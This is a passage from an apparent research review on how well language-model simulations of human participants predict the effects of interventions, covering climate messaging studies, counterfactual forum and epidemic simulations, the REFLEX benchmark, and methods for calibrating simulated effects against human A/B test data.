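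The note to their table instead describes regressions fitted to people from all arms together. If these regressions didn't include the arm as a predictor, they predicted the same response for a person with or without the intervention. Their predicted effects would then be close to zero, apart from chance differences between the people in each arm. That would make the regressions nearly equivalent to assuming that no intervention worked, and the language models did twice as badly as that.

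Part of every method's effect error comes from noise in the human data. With 62 countries and 12 arms, the average arm had only about 80 people per country. The regressions' response errors imply that, with samples this small, measured effects would typically differ from the true effects by at least 5 points for action and about 2 for beliefs or policy support. Even a perfect forecast would therefore have an average effect error of around 3 points, not far below the regressions' 4.3 or 4.4. This noise can't explain why the language models did worse, since Li and Ji compared every method with the same human results.

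### Countries that look well simulated

A government cannot assume that a simulation that reproduces its citizens' answers well will also estimate an intervention's effect on them well. For GPT, the correlation across countries between response error and effect error was 0.22 for beliefs, 0.12 for policy support and −0.08 for action. Only Saudi Arabia and Venezuela were among the ten countries with the lowest error on both measures, and two lists of ten countries drawn at random would share 1.6 on average.

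Li and Ji also found that differences between countries accounted for only about 1% of the variation in response error, but 13% to 16% of the variation in effect error. They see this as a sign that models misjudge how people in particular societies respond to interventions. Chance may explain part of the country differences in effect error, because all 11 effects in a country use the same control group of about 80 people. If that group happened to plant unusually many trees, all 11 measured effects would be too low and the country would look hard to simulate.

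Realism could also mislead someone comparing groups within the population. Claude's response error was 1.2 points lower for people of high social status than for people of low status, but its effect error was 3.9 points higher. For political orientation, both errors were higher for right-leaning people, response error by 5.3 points and effect error by 9.4 points.

### When action follows attitude too closely

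Li and Ji think the models mainly have difficulty predicting behaviour from attitudes. Among real participants, the correlation between climate beliefs and planting trees was only 0.11. In GPT's simulation, it was 0.39 with the original prompt, 0.49 when the model was given similar people's answers, and 0.75 when it first inferred the person's values. The questions about beliefs and action were answered in separate simulations, so the stronger correlations don't come from the model matching its earlier answers.

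People who write about their behaviour usually give reasons for it, so training text probably describes more people who care about the climate and act accordingly than people who care and do nothing. A model trained on this text may therefore simulate people who act on their beliefs too reliably. A message that changes the simulated people's beliefs would then also change their actions too much.

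*Overstating Attitudes, Ignoring Networks* (Choi, Young and Ferrara, 2026) found a similar pattern with false claims about health, climate change and the pandemic. In three surveys with a total of 1,571 Americans and South Koreans, the correlation between believing a claim and being willing to share it was between 0.34 and 0.61, compared with 0.74 to 0.96 in the simulations. People also share claims for entertainment or to express an identity. The simulated participants largely ignored information about whom they talked to, although it helped to predict the real participants' answers.

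These correlations may exaggerate the problem. Choi and colleagues averaged the answers of many models, which removes random variation and so raises correlations. Li and Ji set the *temperature*, which controls how random a model's answers are, to zero, which has a similar effect. A correlation also doesn't measure how much action changes when beliefs do. If every simulated person planted exactly 0.1 more trees for each 10-point increase in belief, the correlation would be perfect, but even a very persuasive message would hardly affect planting.

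The link between belief and action can't explain all of the effect errors either. Asking the model to consider values before responding produced the strongest link but also the most accurate effects overall. However, accuracy improved mostly for beliefs and policy support, so an overly strong link may still contribute to the errors for action.

Models can also get the direction of the link between belief and action wrong. *Can Finetuing LLMs on Small Human Samples Increase Heterogeneity* (Wang, Hunt and colleagues, 2025) simulated 929 Americans who had played robbers choosing between two beaches, one or both of which had new security. GPT-4.1 almost always robbed the beach it had just rated as more likely to be protected, whereas people did so 24.7% of the time.

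Fine-tuning on a quarter of the human data from all eight versions of the experiment brought this figure to 23.8% or 24.4%, depending on how the researchers chose the data. The two resulting models still reproduced only nine and seven of the 13 statistically significant relationships in the human data. Two models fine-tuned on only four versions matched the human figure less closely but reproduced ten and nine of the relationships. These relationships were mostly between beliefs, expected gains and choices, so this is only indirect evidence about the effects of interventions.

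Behaviour is harder to simulate than opinions, even without an intervention. On the SimBench tests, Hu and colleagues found that models predicted stated opinions better than choices between gambles or decisions in moral dilemmas. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) recommends asking simulated people what they just did instead of what they will do, because asking what they will do invites them to state an intention. This is easy to try, but researchers would need to test whether it makes simulated effects more accurate.

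### Rewriting the messages

To see what the simulated effects depended on, Li and Ji had GPT-5.4 rewrite three of the interventions, each in three ways. The first version changed only the wording, the second removed the persuasive elements, and the third reversed the argument. In the message about scientific consensus, "mainly because of human activity" became "while its causes are still under study" in the second version and "mainly because of natural cyclical processes" in the third. They then reran GPT-4o-mini's simulation with each version.

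Removing the persuasive elements reduced GPT's overestimates. The effect error fell by 4.5 points for beliefs and 3.7 for policy support with the consensus message, by 2.3 and 1.8 with a message about growing public concern, and by 1.2 and 0.3 with a letter written as one's future self. The effect error for action showed no coherent pattern.

The simulated attitudes evidently depended on what the text argued. But no real participants read the rewritten messages, so Li and Ji compared the new simulated effects with people's responses to the originals. A smaller error therefore shows only that a weaker message had a smaller simulated effect, not that the model correctly predicted how people would respond to it. The rewrites also changed more than how persuasive the messages were. The weakened consensus message directly cast doubt on whether human activities cause climate change, which was the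 subject of one of the four belief questions.

Li and Ji then left the messages alone and tried to loosen the link between attitudes and behaviour:

- **Separate the two.** They told the model that views and everyday behaviour are related but distinct, and that it should infer them separately. This didn't consistently improve the effects on action.
- **Expect a smaller change in behaviour.** They told the model that behaviour often changes less, or more slowly, than views because of habit, cost and social context. This cut the error in the effect on action by 12% for the consensus message and barely changed it for the message about public concern. For the letter, the error more than tripled, and the overestimate became an underestimate.

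The researcher wants to know how much weaker the effect on behaviour should be for a particular intervention, and a general warning to the model can't provide that information.

Some interventions also lose an essential part when researchers turn them into prompts. Li and Ji point out that the letters work through what people imagine while writing. The original prompt let the model reply only with numbers, so the simulated participants read the instructions but never wrote a letter. GPT overestimated effects on beliefs by an average of 10.1 points for the group of interventions that included the letters, compared with 8.1 for those that presented arguments or facts and 3.3 for those that appealed to social norms or shared values.

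### Small models at temperature zero

The three models were small and cheap even when new, and Li and Ji acknowledge that larger, newer or fine-tuned models may do better. All three experiments were also about climate change, where the link between attitudes and behaviour may be unusually weak.

Setting the temperature to zero may have distorted the effects on action in particular. Suppose a model gives a simulated person a 40% chance of planting eight trees and a 60% chance of planting none. A message raises the chance of planting eight to 55%, so the expected number rises from 3.2 to 4.4 trees. At temperature zero, the model gives only its most likely answer, so the person goes from no trees to eight. If the message had raised the chance to only 49%, the answer wouldn't have changed. Such jumps partly average out over thousands of different people, but the average change in their answers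 may still differ from the average change in the expected number.

### Newer models and other subjects

More capable models and richer personas don't always solve the problem. *AI-Assisted Variance Reduction in Randomized Experiments* (2026) tested GPT-5.4 with digital twins whose personas were about 127,000 characters long. The two experiments, with 600 people each, compared opt-in and opt-out choices. The measured effects were about 4 percentage points for organ donation and 25 for green energy, but the twins' effects were −28 and −20. The researchers used the model's probabilities for each answer, so sampling at temperature zero can't explain the discrepancy.

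Claude Sonnet 5.5's results in Shao and colleagues' American climate experiment suggest that simulations may still link attitudes and behaviour too strongly in late 2026. Measured in standard deviations, real people's intentions changed 0.02 times as much as their beliefs about others' support for climate action, compared with 0.43 times in the simulation. The human effect on intentions is uncertain, but even the top of its 95% confidence interval gives a ratio of only 0.18. Sonnet did not overestimate the effect on intentions, possibly because it underestimated the change in beliefs so much. This evidence is indirect because the comparison uses intentions rather than actions, and beliefs about other people rather than people's own attitudes.

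*Passing Coarse Marginal Checks Can Be Cheap* (2026) reports a preregistered study of simulated players in a strategic game. Simple personas were enough to pass rough checks of overall behaviour, but the estimates of how players responded to a change in the chance of another round were imprecise. Passing the checks therefore did little to establish that the simulated response was correct, although the imprecision doesn't show that it was wrong.

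A simulation can predict people's choices correctly without reproducing how they reached them. In a test of sunscreen concepts, *Reason-Mediated Behavioral Models for Auditing LLM Social Simulators* (2026) found that real people's stated reasons helped to predict their choices, but that models did not reliably reproduce the path from reasons to choices. If a new advertisement changes one of those reasons, a model that correctly predicted the favourite concept might still fail to predict the advertisement's effect on choices.

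Other results are more favourable to realism. In *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results*, adding personas brought the spread of simulated answers much closer to the human spread in two experiments, and the simulations still correctly showed an effect. In a third, the spread hardly changed, but adding personas removed a simulated effect that people hadn't shown. These tests covered only whether an effect appeared, not its size.

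Starting from people's real views can also matter. When Pohl and colleagues had models simulate people's initial views, all the models got them wrong, and the simulated changes in view after reading Reddit comments differed significantly from the human ones. When they gave the models the real initial views, the final views that some models predicted no longer differed significantly from people's.

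## Simulated and observed trends over time and in interacting groups

Some interventions take weeks to work, or work partly through other people. Suppose a discussion forum shows a reminder of its rules above the comment box. The reminder might make a few users more polite this week, and other users might be more polite next week because they read those comments. To predict the result, a researcher has to simulate the weeks in order, including comments from each week in the prompts for the next.

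### Two branches from one history

*SOCIOVERSE2* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a platform that simulates counterfactuals by *branching*. The researcher runs the simulation up to a chosen step, makes two copies, changes one thing in one of them, and lets both continue. The platform gives both branches the same past by replaying the recorded actions instead of generating them again, and by restoring each participant's memory of them. In one example, a simulation of how opinions spread branches after step 4. Only one branch gets a media campaign, at step 5, and both run to step 8.

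The simulated effect is now a series of differences, one for each step t after the branching point:

simulated effect at t = outcome at t with the change − outcome at t without it

Zhang and colleagues attribute these differences to the change alone, because the branches share their population, history and random seed. This is justified only if rerunning an unchanged branch would give the same result. But a single comment that differs by chance alters the prompts of everyone who reads it, so two branches could diverge even without an intervention. As in simpler simulations, repeated runs average out this noise and show how large it is.

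Even without noise, the difference between the branches describes only the simulated forum. *From Plausible to Causal* (Goyal, Chandrasekharan and colleagues, 2026) calls such results "simulator-conditional causal estimates". The researcher decides which branch gets the intervention, so nothing else can explain the difference within the simulation, but real users may respond differently.

### The trend gap

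In an invented example, 10% of the forum's comments are hostile, and the share is rising by one percentage point a week. The forum's operators simulate the next three weeks with and without the reminder, then run the forum for those three weeks without it.

| Hostile comments (%) | Start | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed, no reminder | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 |
| Simulated, no reminder | 10 | 12 | 14 | 16 |
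| Simulated, with reminder | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 |

The simulated series with and without the reminder differ by 3 points in week 3, which is the simulated benefit of the reminder. The simulation also makes the forum too hostile, and this error offsets the benefit, so the simulated series with the reminder is identical to the observed series. Comparing only those two series would suggest that the reminder does nothing.

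The *trend gap* is the difference, at each point in time, between a simulated series and the series observed under the same conditions. Without the reminder, the gap is 0, 1, 2 and 3 points over the four weeks. Subtracting it from the simulated series with the reminder gives 10 in all four weeks, so the corrected forecast is that the reminder would stop the rise. This applies the correction from the health insurer's example to each week separately.

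The correction assumes that the trend gap is the same in both arms. The forum can't check this, because it has never shown the reminder. At least three explanations fit its data equally well:

| Error in the simulation | True series with the reminder | True effect in week 3 |
|---|---|---|
| It adds a point a week in both arms | 10, 10, 10, 10 | −3 |
| It doubles every rise | 10, 10.5, 11, 11.5 | −1.5 |
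| It adds a point a week only without the reminder | 10, 11, 12, 13 | 0 |

Researchers often test a forecast on a *held-out period*, real data that they set aside while building the model. The forum could measure the trend gap in week 1, assume that it grows by a point a week, and predict the observed series for weeks 2 and 3. Its predictions, 12% and 13%, would be exactly right. But this tests only how the gap develops without the reminder, and all three explanations in the table would pass. To tell them apart, the forum needs data from people who saw the reminder.

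### How errors build up

Trend gaps tend to grow when a simulation feeds on its own output. Suppose the model adds a new error, e, at every step, and a proportion r of the existing error carries over:

gap at t = r × (gap at t − 1) + e

With e = 1 and r = 1, the gap is 1, 2 and 3 points in the first three weeks, as in the forum. If half of the error fades each week (r = 0.5), the gap never exceeds 2 points. If hostile comments provoke even more hostile replies (r = 1.5), the gap is 4.75 points in week 3 and 49 in week 8.

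Feedback can also make the gap differ between arms, so the equal-gap assumption is least safe for interventions that change how people influence each other. Suppose the model adds one point of error a week in both arms, but the reminder makes users less likely to copy each other's hostility, so r is 1 without it and 0.5 with it. By week 3, the gap is 3 points without the reminder and 1.75 points with it. Subtracting 3 points from both arms would exaggerate the reminder's benefit by 1.25 points.

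*Coupling Macro Dynamics and Micro States for Long-Horizon Social Simulation* (2026) attributes drift in long simulations to the way most simulators carry information forward, through prompts and simple rules for what to remember. Over many steps, the simulators lose details that matter for decisions, so the simulated trends become unstable and match real ones poorly.

### Matching beliefs or actions is not enough

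In *Bias Cascade*, Zheng, Yao and colleagues (2026) study how errors build up from a person's beliefs to the behaviour of a group. They construct two examples to prove that a model can match people at one stage and still get the effect of an intervention wrong.

In the example about beliefs, an intervention raises the probability that a person thinks cooperation is worthwhile from 1/4 to 3/4. The model reproduces both figures. Real people cooperate exactly when they think it worthwhile, so the intervention raises their cooperation rate by 1/2. The simulated participants always cooperate, perhaps because training has made the model agreeable, so the simulated effect on cooperation is zero.

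The example about actions has two players, here called Ann and Ben, who choose 0 or 1 in each of two rounds. They succeed if their choices match in the second round. Both choose at random in the first round, and Ann always repeats her choice in the second.

- **Without the intervention**, Ben doesn't see Ann's choice and repeats his own. They match half of the time, both in reality and in the simulation.
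- **With the intervention**, Ben sees Ann's choice before round two. The real Ben copies it, so they always match. The simulated Ben does the opposite, so they never match.

The true effect on the success rate is +1/2 and the simulated effect is −1/2. Yet in both reality and the simulation, each player chooses 1 exactly half the time in every round and both arms. A researcher who compared only how often individuals chose each option would find a perfect match and miss the error, which is only in how Ben's choice depends on Ann's.

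These proofs show what can go wrong, not how often it does. For that, Zheng and colleagues turn to experiments.

### Thirty classic experiments

Their benchmark, REFLEX, contains simulated versions of 30 classic experiments on topics such as cooperation, markets and the spread of new behaviour. Each task changes one thing, such as whether group members can punish those who contribute too little. The simulated participants see only what a person in their position would see, and most tasks run for several rounds. A program calculates the consequences of their actions and measures the difference between the arms. In a separate test, the model reads a description of the experiment and states the direction of the effect.

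The *net directional score* is the share of results in the same direction as the human finding minus the share in the opposite direction. It runs from −1 to 1, and guessing the direction by coin toss would score 0 on average. GLM-5.3 had the best scores of the eight models on both tests:

| GLM-5.3 | Right direction | Opposite direction | No effect | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stating the effect | 92.0% | 7.3% | 0.7% | 0.847 |
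| Producing it in a simulation | 66.0% | 20.7% | 13.3% | 0.453 |

The other models also did better at stating effects than at producing them. Their simulation scores ranged from 0.140 to 0.307. The eight models include Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-6 Luna, but not the strongest models of late 2026.

The score of 0.847 is only slightly better than the 0.80 that someone would get by always answering "positive", because the human effect, as Zheng and colleagues define it, is positive in 27 of the 30 tasks. The models may also remember these famous results. The gap between the two scores is therefore a poor measure of how much understanding is lost in simulation. The low simulation scores are still informative on their own, because a simulation that reverses one effect in five is a risky guide to policy.

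Giving GLM-5.3 its own prediction before the simulation raised its score only to 0.520, an improvement that could be due to chance. Rewording the general role-playing instruction had a larger effect, with scores ranging from 0.220 to 0.593 across five paraphrases, a wider range than across the eight models.

Zheng and colleagues had GLM-5.3 write fixed rules for the participants to follow. These rules scored 0.853, which shows that the right answers were achievable in the simulated environments. GLM-5.3 knew how each environment worked when it wrote the rules, so the score doesn't show that rules would do as well in a new experiment.

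Two of the failures resemble the two proofs. One task tests whether a comment that starts with a score of +1 attracts more upvotes from later readers than one that starts at 0. In the run that Zheng and colleagues describe in detail, all 12 simulated readers upvoted the comment in both arms, so the extra vote had no effect. Claude Sonnet 5.5 came close to a similar ceiling in the facilitated discussions that Shao and colleagues audited.

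The other task compares how a new behaviour spreads through a tightly clustered network and a random one. Real people adopt it more in the clustered network, where they hear about it from several contacts. In one simulated run, half of the participants who heard about the behaviour adopted it, whichever network they were in. But in the clustered network, the people linking one neighbourhood to the rest declined, so only 8 of the 14 potential adopters heard about it. In the end, 4 of 14 adopted it there, compared with 7 of 14 in the random network. The simulated participants didn't respond more strongly to hearing from several contacts, and the refusals by those linking people then reversed the effect.

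Zheng and colleagues also rated the length of each task's *causal chain* from 1 to 4. At level 1, the intervention affects the outcome through a single action. At level 2, it first passes through one response from another participant or the environment. Level 3 outcomes build up over several rounds, and level 4 involves guessing other people's strategies, combining many contributions or passing knowledge down generations. Simulated effects were counted as positive when they went in the same direction as the human effect. On this measure, the effect fell by about half its standard deviation across a task's runs with each additional level.

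This fits the idea that errors accumulate, but the evidence is modest. It covers only 30 tasks, the ratings involve judgement, and tasks with long chains may be harder for other reasons. The pattern also has large exceptions. A level 4 task on solving problems with occasional contact scored a perfect 1.000 across the eight models, while a level 2 task on joining public projects scored −0.800.

### Forecasting hospital admissions

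REFLEX has human results for both arms of every experiment, but simulations of whole societies usually have real data only for what actually happened.

Mao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating adaptive human behavior into epidemic models with large language models*, simulated how people in France changed their behaviour during the COVID-19 pandemic. They started from pre-pandemic diaries in which people listed everyone they met on an ordinary day. Each week, they gave a language model the current restrictions and state of the epidemic, and it selected which of these meetings would still take place. A conventional epidemic model used the remaining contacts to calculate infections and hospital admissions, which went into the next week's prompt.

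Mao and colleagues used GPT-4o mini to make four-week forecasts from 13 starting points in autumn 2020. They compared these with forecasts from the same epidemic model using contacts estimated from mobility data. Their score penalizes forecasts for missing the outcome and for giving needlessly wide ranges. At two to four weeks, the GPT-4o mini forecasts had 46% to 54% lower error than the mobility-based forecasts.

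Part of this advantage may come from the language model's ability to reduce contacts as admissions rose. The mobility-based version kept contacts at their last known level because future mobility data didn't exist at the time of each forecast. The result doesn't show whether a simple rule linking contacts to admissions would have worked as well. Mao and colleagues hid the dates and the name of the disease from the model, but they can't rule out that it used what it had learned about the pandemic.

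The largest errors came just before the second national lockdown, which the forecasts did not account for. Even when Mao and colleagues supplied the policies France actually adopted, the average error in admissions grew from 2.8% after one week to 21.7% after four.

They then branched the simulation. Keeping the milder measures of late October instead of imposing the lockdown led to 45.8% more admissions over four weeks. Later, keeping the lockdown measures instead of relaxing them led to 9.6% fewer. As expected, longer delays had larger effects. *LLM Powered Social Digital Twins* (2026) recommends checking for expected patterns like this, such as stricter policies producing more compliance, but treats them only as evidence of plausibility.

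### Why a good forecast does not validate the other branch

Another result from the French study shows that a good fit to observed data can be weak evidence about a counterfactual. To reconstruct the epidemic from March 2020 to July 2021, Mao and colleagues multiplied all contacts by a correction factor, which they adjusted over time to fit the observed admissions. Even a version that assumed people kept all their usual contacts throughout the pandemic came within about 2% of total admissions once the factor was fitted.

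This version could not be trusted to estimate the effect of a lockdown, because its contacts are the same with and without one and the correction factor absorbs the difference. If a researcher kept the fitted factor and removed the lockdown from the simulation, it would predict no change in admissions. It overestimated admissions of adults under 65 by 24% and underestimated those of older people by 10%. Comparing age groups revealed these errors, but a simulation could fit every age group and still be wrong about a policy that nobody tried.

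Mao and colleagues used the same correction factor in all of their policy scenarios, which is the equal-gap assumption in percentages instead of points. They acknowledge that their tests on real admissions don't establish how accurate any individual counterfactual effect is.

A forecast can also be accurate because it keeps receiving real data. Zhang and colleagues predicted monthly consumer confidence in the United States, the European Union and Japan from simulated households, and beat 12 statistical methods in each. They blended each prediction with the previous month's official figure. In a separate American test, leaving this figure out raised the average error from 1.36 to 2.53 points. A simulation of what would have happened under a different government policy couldn't use this correction, because no official figures exist for that scenario.

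### Opinions on social media

In *MF-LLM*, Mi, Yang and colleagues (2025) tried to keep simulated opinions from drifting away from real ones. One language model keeps a running summary of what the crowd is saying, and another uses it to write each user's next post. Mi and colleagues fine-tuned both models on real discussions from the Chinese platform Weibo. They measured the mismatch between simulated and real posts with the *KL divergence*, which is zero when two distributions are identical. The divergence was 47% lower than for an untuned version of the same model that was given only each user's profile and the topic.

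Mi and colleagues also forecast how a rumour about the hurdler Liu Xiang would spread. Starting from real posts up to step 70, the model predicted a prevalence of 0.645, and the actual figure was 0.643. Forecasts that started earlier were less accurate, and the researchers warn that small early deviations may compound. The simulation reproduced some turning points in the real series only after they added the outside events that had caused them.

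Mi and colleagues then simulated attempts to stop the rumour. A single intervention at step 34 slowed the rumour, but it later rebounded. Adding a second intervention at step 80 kept it down. No one tried either intervention on Weibo, so the human benchmark covers only the rumour's natural course.

The same limit applies to Zhang and colleagues' simulation of Twitter users during three American protest movements. The simulation combined 300 users simulated by a language model with 700 who followed simple rules. Its average attitudes had correlations of 0.61 to 0.76 with the real averages over 14 half-day steps, but these correlations do not reflect errors in the overall level. The simulation also tested changes to the platform, such as showing users opposing opinions, but there were no human results to compare with these tests.

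### Moderating a simulated forum

Fidone, Passaro and Guidotti (2025), in *Evaluating Online Moderation Via LLM-Powered Counterfactual Simulations*, ran two parallel versions of a simulated forum, one with moderation and one without. In each, 30 simulated users posted and replied for 50 steps, and a classifier scored every text for toxicity. In the moderated version, a user who wrote something toxic received a warning, which stayed in that user's memory. The two versions used the same random seeds, so a user with the same prompt in both wrote the same text. After a warning, differences could spread from the warned user to others who read that user's milder comments.

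In five runs, a standard warning changed total toxicity by −6% to +5%. A warning written for the individual user, in a tone chosen by the simulated moderator, changed it by −11% to 0%, and toxicity was lower than with the standard warning in every run. All five runs used the same 30 profiles and the same small model, so this consistency is weak evidence that the result would hold for other users.

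Banning users after their second toxic text cut total toxicity by about half, but it also removed 45% of all posts and comments. This result depends less on simulating people's reactions, because banned users can't post, however they react to the ban.

Fidone and colleagues used a collection of Reddit comments as the human benchmark. They chose the prompt whose simulated users, without moderation, best matched the toxicity of these comments, and also found similar links between toxicity and personality. These checks cover only the arm without warnings, and Li and Ji's climate experiments showed that a prompt chosen this way can predict effects poorly. Reddit also has moderators, so the comments may already reflect moderation. The study had no human data on how people respond to the warnings, and Fidone and colleagues say this comparison still needs to be done.

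According to *Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling* (2026), a review of 35 papers on social simulation with language models found that 22 relied mainly on human or machine judgements of whether the simulated behaviour seemed believable.

Some questions about moderation need even more accurate simulations than the average effect does. Goyal and colleagues consider a moderator who wants to know whether a thread that turned into harassment would have stayed civil if a bot had replied to the first rude message. In their invented example, 30% of threads escalate without the bot and 8% with it. If the bot never makes a thread worse, the probability that it would have saved an escalated thread is

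1 − 0.08 / 0.30 = 73%

Suppose a simulation overstates both rates by 20 points, giving 50% and 28%. The errors cancel, so the effect is still 22 points, but the probability falls to 1 − 0.28 / 0.50 = 44%. To answer the moderator's question, a simulation must get the rate right in both arms.

### Groups that discuss a decision

*Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results* has a much stronger human benchmark, a set of randomized experiments by Kertzer and colleagues on foreign-policy decisions. The experiments had 406 groups of equals and 365 groups with a leader and advisers discuss scenarios in online chatrooms. Both arms contained real groups, so the researchers could compare simulated effects directly with human ones.

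They simulated each group with GPT-4o, using the same number of members, the same roles and the same version of the scenario. The simulated members read a shared chat, decided in each round whether to contribute, and gave their final answers privately. The simulated effects had the same direction as the human ones in five of the six comparisons. Guessing by coin toss would do at least this well 11% of the time. When the researchers also took statistical significance into account, four of the six agreed.

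In one disagreement, human groups of equals judged an incident with more deaths to be more deliberate, but the simulated groups showed no clear effect. The other disagreement was about whether groups reject a proposal because it comes from an adversary. Human groups with a leader showed no clear effect, while the simulated ones showed a significant effect in the unexpected direction.

The simulation may have predicted most directions correctly without reproducing how groups discuss. On two of the three tasks, simulated members ended up closer to agreement than real members did. The interventions changed the scenario, for example by describing the same choice in terms of lives lost or lives saved. Kertzer and colleagues found that discussion did not significantly weaken the effects of these changes on people, so a model that responds to the wording as individuals do could also predict the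 direction of the effects in groups. REFLEX is a harder test of simulated interaction because many of its interventions alter how people interact, for example by changing who can communicate with whom. On its seven tasks about networks and communication, the eight models averaged a simulation score of only 0.011.

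## Correcting simulated effects with human data

Researchers can use human data to correct simulated effects as well as to test them. For example, GPT-4's predictions for the 70 survey experiments were exaggerated, but multiplying them all by a single factor made them much more accurate.

That correction needed only the results of past experiments. Researchers can also measure some people in the new experiment and use the simulation to make the result more precise, or fine-tune the model on past experiments before running the simulation.

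### Learning a correction from past experiments

A single correction factor works only if the model exaggerates every effect to the same degree. *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren, 2026) describes a more flexible correction for simulated A/B tests, which are randomized experiments on users. It treats a simulated outcome as a *surrogate*, a medical term for a quick measurement that stands in for a slower one, as blood pressure can stand in for strokes. A surrogate doesn't have to equal the real outcome as long as researchers know how to convert one into the other.

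The correction takes three steps:

1. Simulate the people from past experiments, each in the arm they were actually in.
2. Fit a *calibration function*, μ(x, ŷ), which gives the average real outcome of people with traits x and simulated outcome ŷ.
3. Simulate the new experiment, convert every simulated outcome with this function, and subtract one arm's average from the other's.

calibrated ATE = mean of μ(X, Ŷ) with the intervention − mean of μ(X, Ŷ) without it

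In the invented example of the health insurer, the simulated members exercise on 3.8 days a week without the message and 4.5 with it. Suppose that in past experiments, members with these simulated outcomes actually exercised on 3.0 and 3.5 days, and that the function is a straight line through these points. The calibrated effect is then 0.5 days instead of 0.7. The level bias of 0.8 days in the control arm does not affect this estimate, because the function removes it.

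The calibrated effect is correct under two conditions. *Surrogacy* requires the simulated outcome to capture everything about the intervention that affects behaviour, so that among people with the same traits and the same simulated outcome, the intervention makes no further difference to the real outcome. If the real message includes a picture that the prompt omits, and the picture motivates people to exercise, then recipients will exercise more than non-recipients with the same traits and simulated outcome, and surrogacy fails.

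*Comparability* requires the relation between simulated and real outcomes to be the same in the new experiment as in the old ones. It fails if an extra simulated day of exercise corresponded to 0.7 real days in the old experiments but corresponds to only 0.3 in the new one. The old experiments must also cover the range of simulated outcomes that occurs in the new one, because the function has no data to support it outside the range they cover.

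Randomness in the model's answers causes a further error. Even if the model's average answer is a perfect surrogate, a straight line fitted to single noisy answers is too flat, and the calibration recovers only a fraction R of the true effect:

R = V / (V + σ² / K)

Here V is the part of the variation in the model's average answers that people's traits don't explain, σ² is the variance of the noise in one answer, and K is the number of answers averaged per case. If V and σ² are equal, one answer per case recovers half the effect and ten recover 91%.

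### Question headlines on Upworthy

Persson and colleagues tested this on the archive of Upworthy, a website that randomly showed visitors different headlines for the same article and recorded how many clicked. The archive covers 32,487 tests from 2013 to 2015. They kept 3,603 pairs of headlines and used the 417 in which only one headline was a question to estimate the effect of that phrasing. GPT-4o-mini forecast a typical reader's click rate ten times for each headline, without personas. The researchers then calibrated each pair's forecasts with functions fitted to other pairs.

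| | Effect of a question on clicks (percentage points) | Share of the human effect | Gap from the human effect (standard errors) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | −0.116 | | |
| GPT-4o-mini, uncalibrated | −0.045 | 39% | 2.7 |
| Linear calibration | −0.056 | 48% | 2.3 |
| Random forest | −0.079 | 68% | 1.2 |
| Boosted trees | −0.072 | 62% | 1.4 |

Random forests and boosted trees combine many small decision trees, so they can fit curves that a straight line misses. In a separate check on click rates rather than the effect, the researchers fitted the functions to the earliest 80% of the question tests and predicted the click rates in the rest. Linear calibration was off by 0.2 percentage points on average. Spotify's *When Can LLMs Replace Humans in A/B Tests?*, a plain-language account of the work, reports that this was 3.8 standard errors from the human benchmark. Both tree methods were within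 1.6 standard errors.

Persson and colleagues conclude that the tree methods close the gap to the human effect. The gap is no longer statistically significant, but the estimates are still about a third too small. The random forest would pass an equivalence test only if the margin were at least about 0.09 percentage points, which is three-quarters of the effect.

Two more details cast doubt on the calibrated effect. Boosted trees gave an effect of about −0.10 points with five answers per headline and −0.072 with ten. The estimate with five was closer to the human effect, although more answers should help. The calibration functions also used headline length, so if questions tend to be shorter or longer than other headlines, part of the calibrated effect may come from length rather than from GPT-4o-mini's predictions.

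Upworthy is also close to an ideal case, as Spotify points out. The interventions are short texts, the outcome is a click, and language models were trained on a lot of text about what makes headlines attractive. Few companies have thousands of past experiments of a single type, as Upworthy does.

### A new kind of intervention

Past experiments can show that surrogacy is false. If it holds, the average calibrated outcome in each arm should match the average real outcome, apart from chance, in data the researcher didn't use to fit the function. A clear mismatch refutes surrogacy if the function fits the data well. But a researcher can only run this check on interventions that people have already received.

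Suppose the insurer has calibrated its simulation on dozens of encouraging messages and now considers paying members for each workout. A simulated effect of 0.7 days corresponded to a real effect of 0.5 days for the messages. The same simulated effect might correspond to 0.2 or 1.5 days for payments, and the insurer couldn't tell which from the message experiments.

Persson and colleagues derive a limit on the calibrated effect's error when the old and new data overlap only partly. When they compared early and late Upworthy tests, the two distributions overlapped by only about 18%, and the limit was 3.3. Click rates lie between 0 and 1, so a limit that large ruled out nothing. The actual error was at most 0.013 percentage points, partly because click rates had shifted by similar amounts in both arms. The insurer couldn't have known the error was that small without the late results.

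A calibration function also applies only to the model it was fitted to. Spotify warns that a function fitted today may be invalid in six months because providers update their models, and recommends fitting new functions on new user experiments.

### Calibrating on behaviour before the experiment

Hut and Masoero (2026), in *Can AI Agents Simulate A/B Test Outcomes?*, tried to derive a correction from data companies already have. They took 67 past marketing tests from Amazon, each comparing two versions of text, images or layout. For each test, a general-purpose model simulated 1,000 of the customers who had taken part, using personas based on their shopping behaviour. Every simulated customer saw both versions and either clicked or didn't.

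They split the result's error into a *subsampling error*, which shrinks as they simulate more of the customers, and an *approximation error*, which would remain even if they simulated all of them.

The simulations got the direction of the effect right in 70% of tests, but the average error was several times as large as the median real effect. To see whether the results would lead to the right decisions, Hut and Masoero sorted each test into "launch", "harmful" or "inconclusive" by the probability that the effect was positive. The simulated and real decisions agreed in 41% of tests, compared with 33% for random guessing. Amazon's simulations overestimated the effects of the changes, whereas GPT-4o-mini underestimated the effect of question headlines, so a correction learned from one set of experiments could make the estimates for another set worse.

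For the calibration, they went back to the period before each test:

1. They removed each customer's recorded clicks from the persona and simulated that customer with the control version.
2. They fitted an S-shaped curve that converts the simulated click rates into the recorded ones.
3. They simulated the test itself and converted the results with the same curve.

On 16 of the tests, this reduced the squared error about 77-fold, with the noise in the human results subtracted. That makes the typical error about nine times smaller.

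The simulated customers clicked too often, so the curve lowers their click rates and pulls the simulated effects towards zero. The real effects were small, so predicting no effect in every test would also have removed most of the error. Hut and Masoero don't compare their results with that prediction or report how often the calibrated effects had the right direction. The curve also comes entirely from customers who hadn't seen the new version, so it can correct the size of an effect only if the model makes the same kind of error in both arms.

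The test was also easier than real use in that Hut and Masoero knew which customers had taken part in each experiment, while a company planning a new one would have to predict who would take part.

### Adding predictions to a human sample

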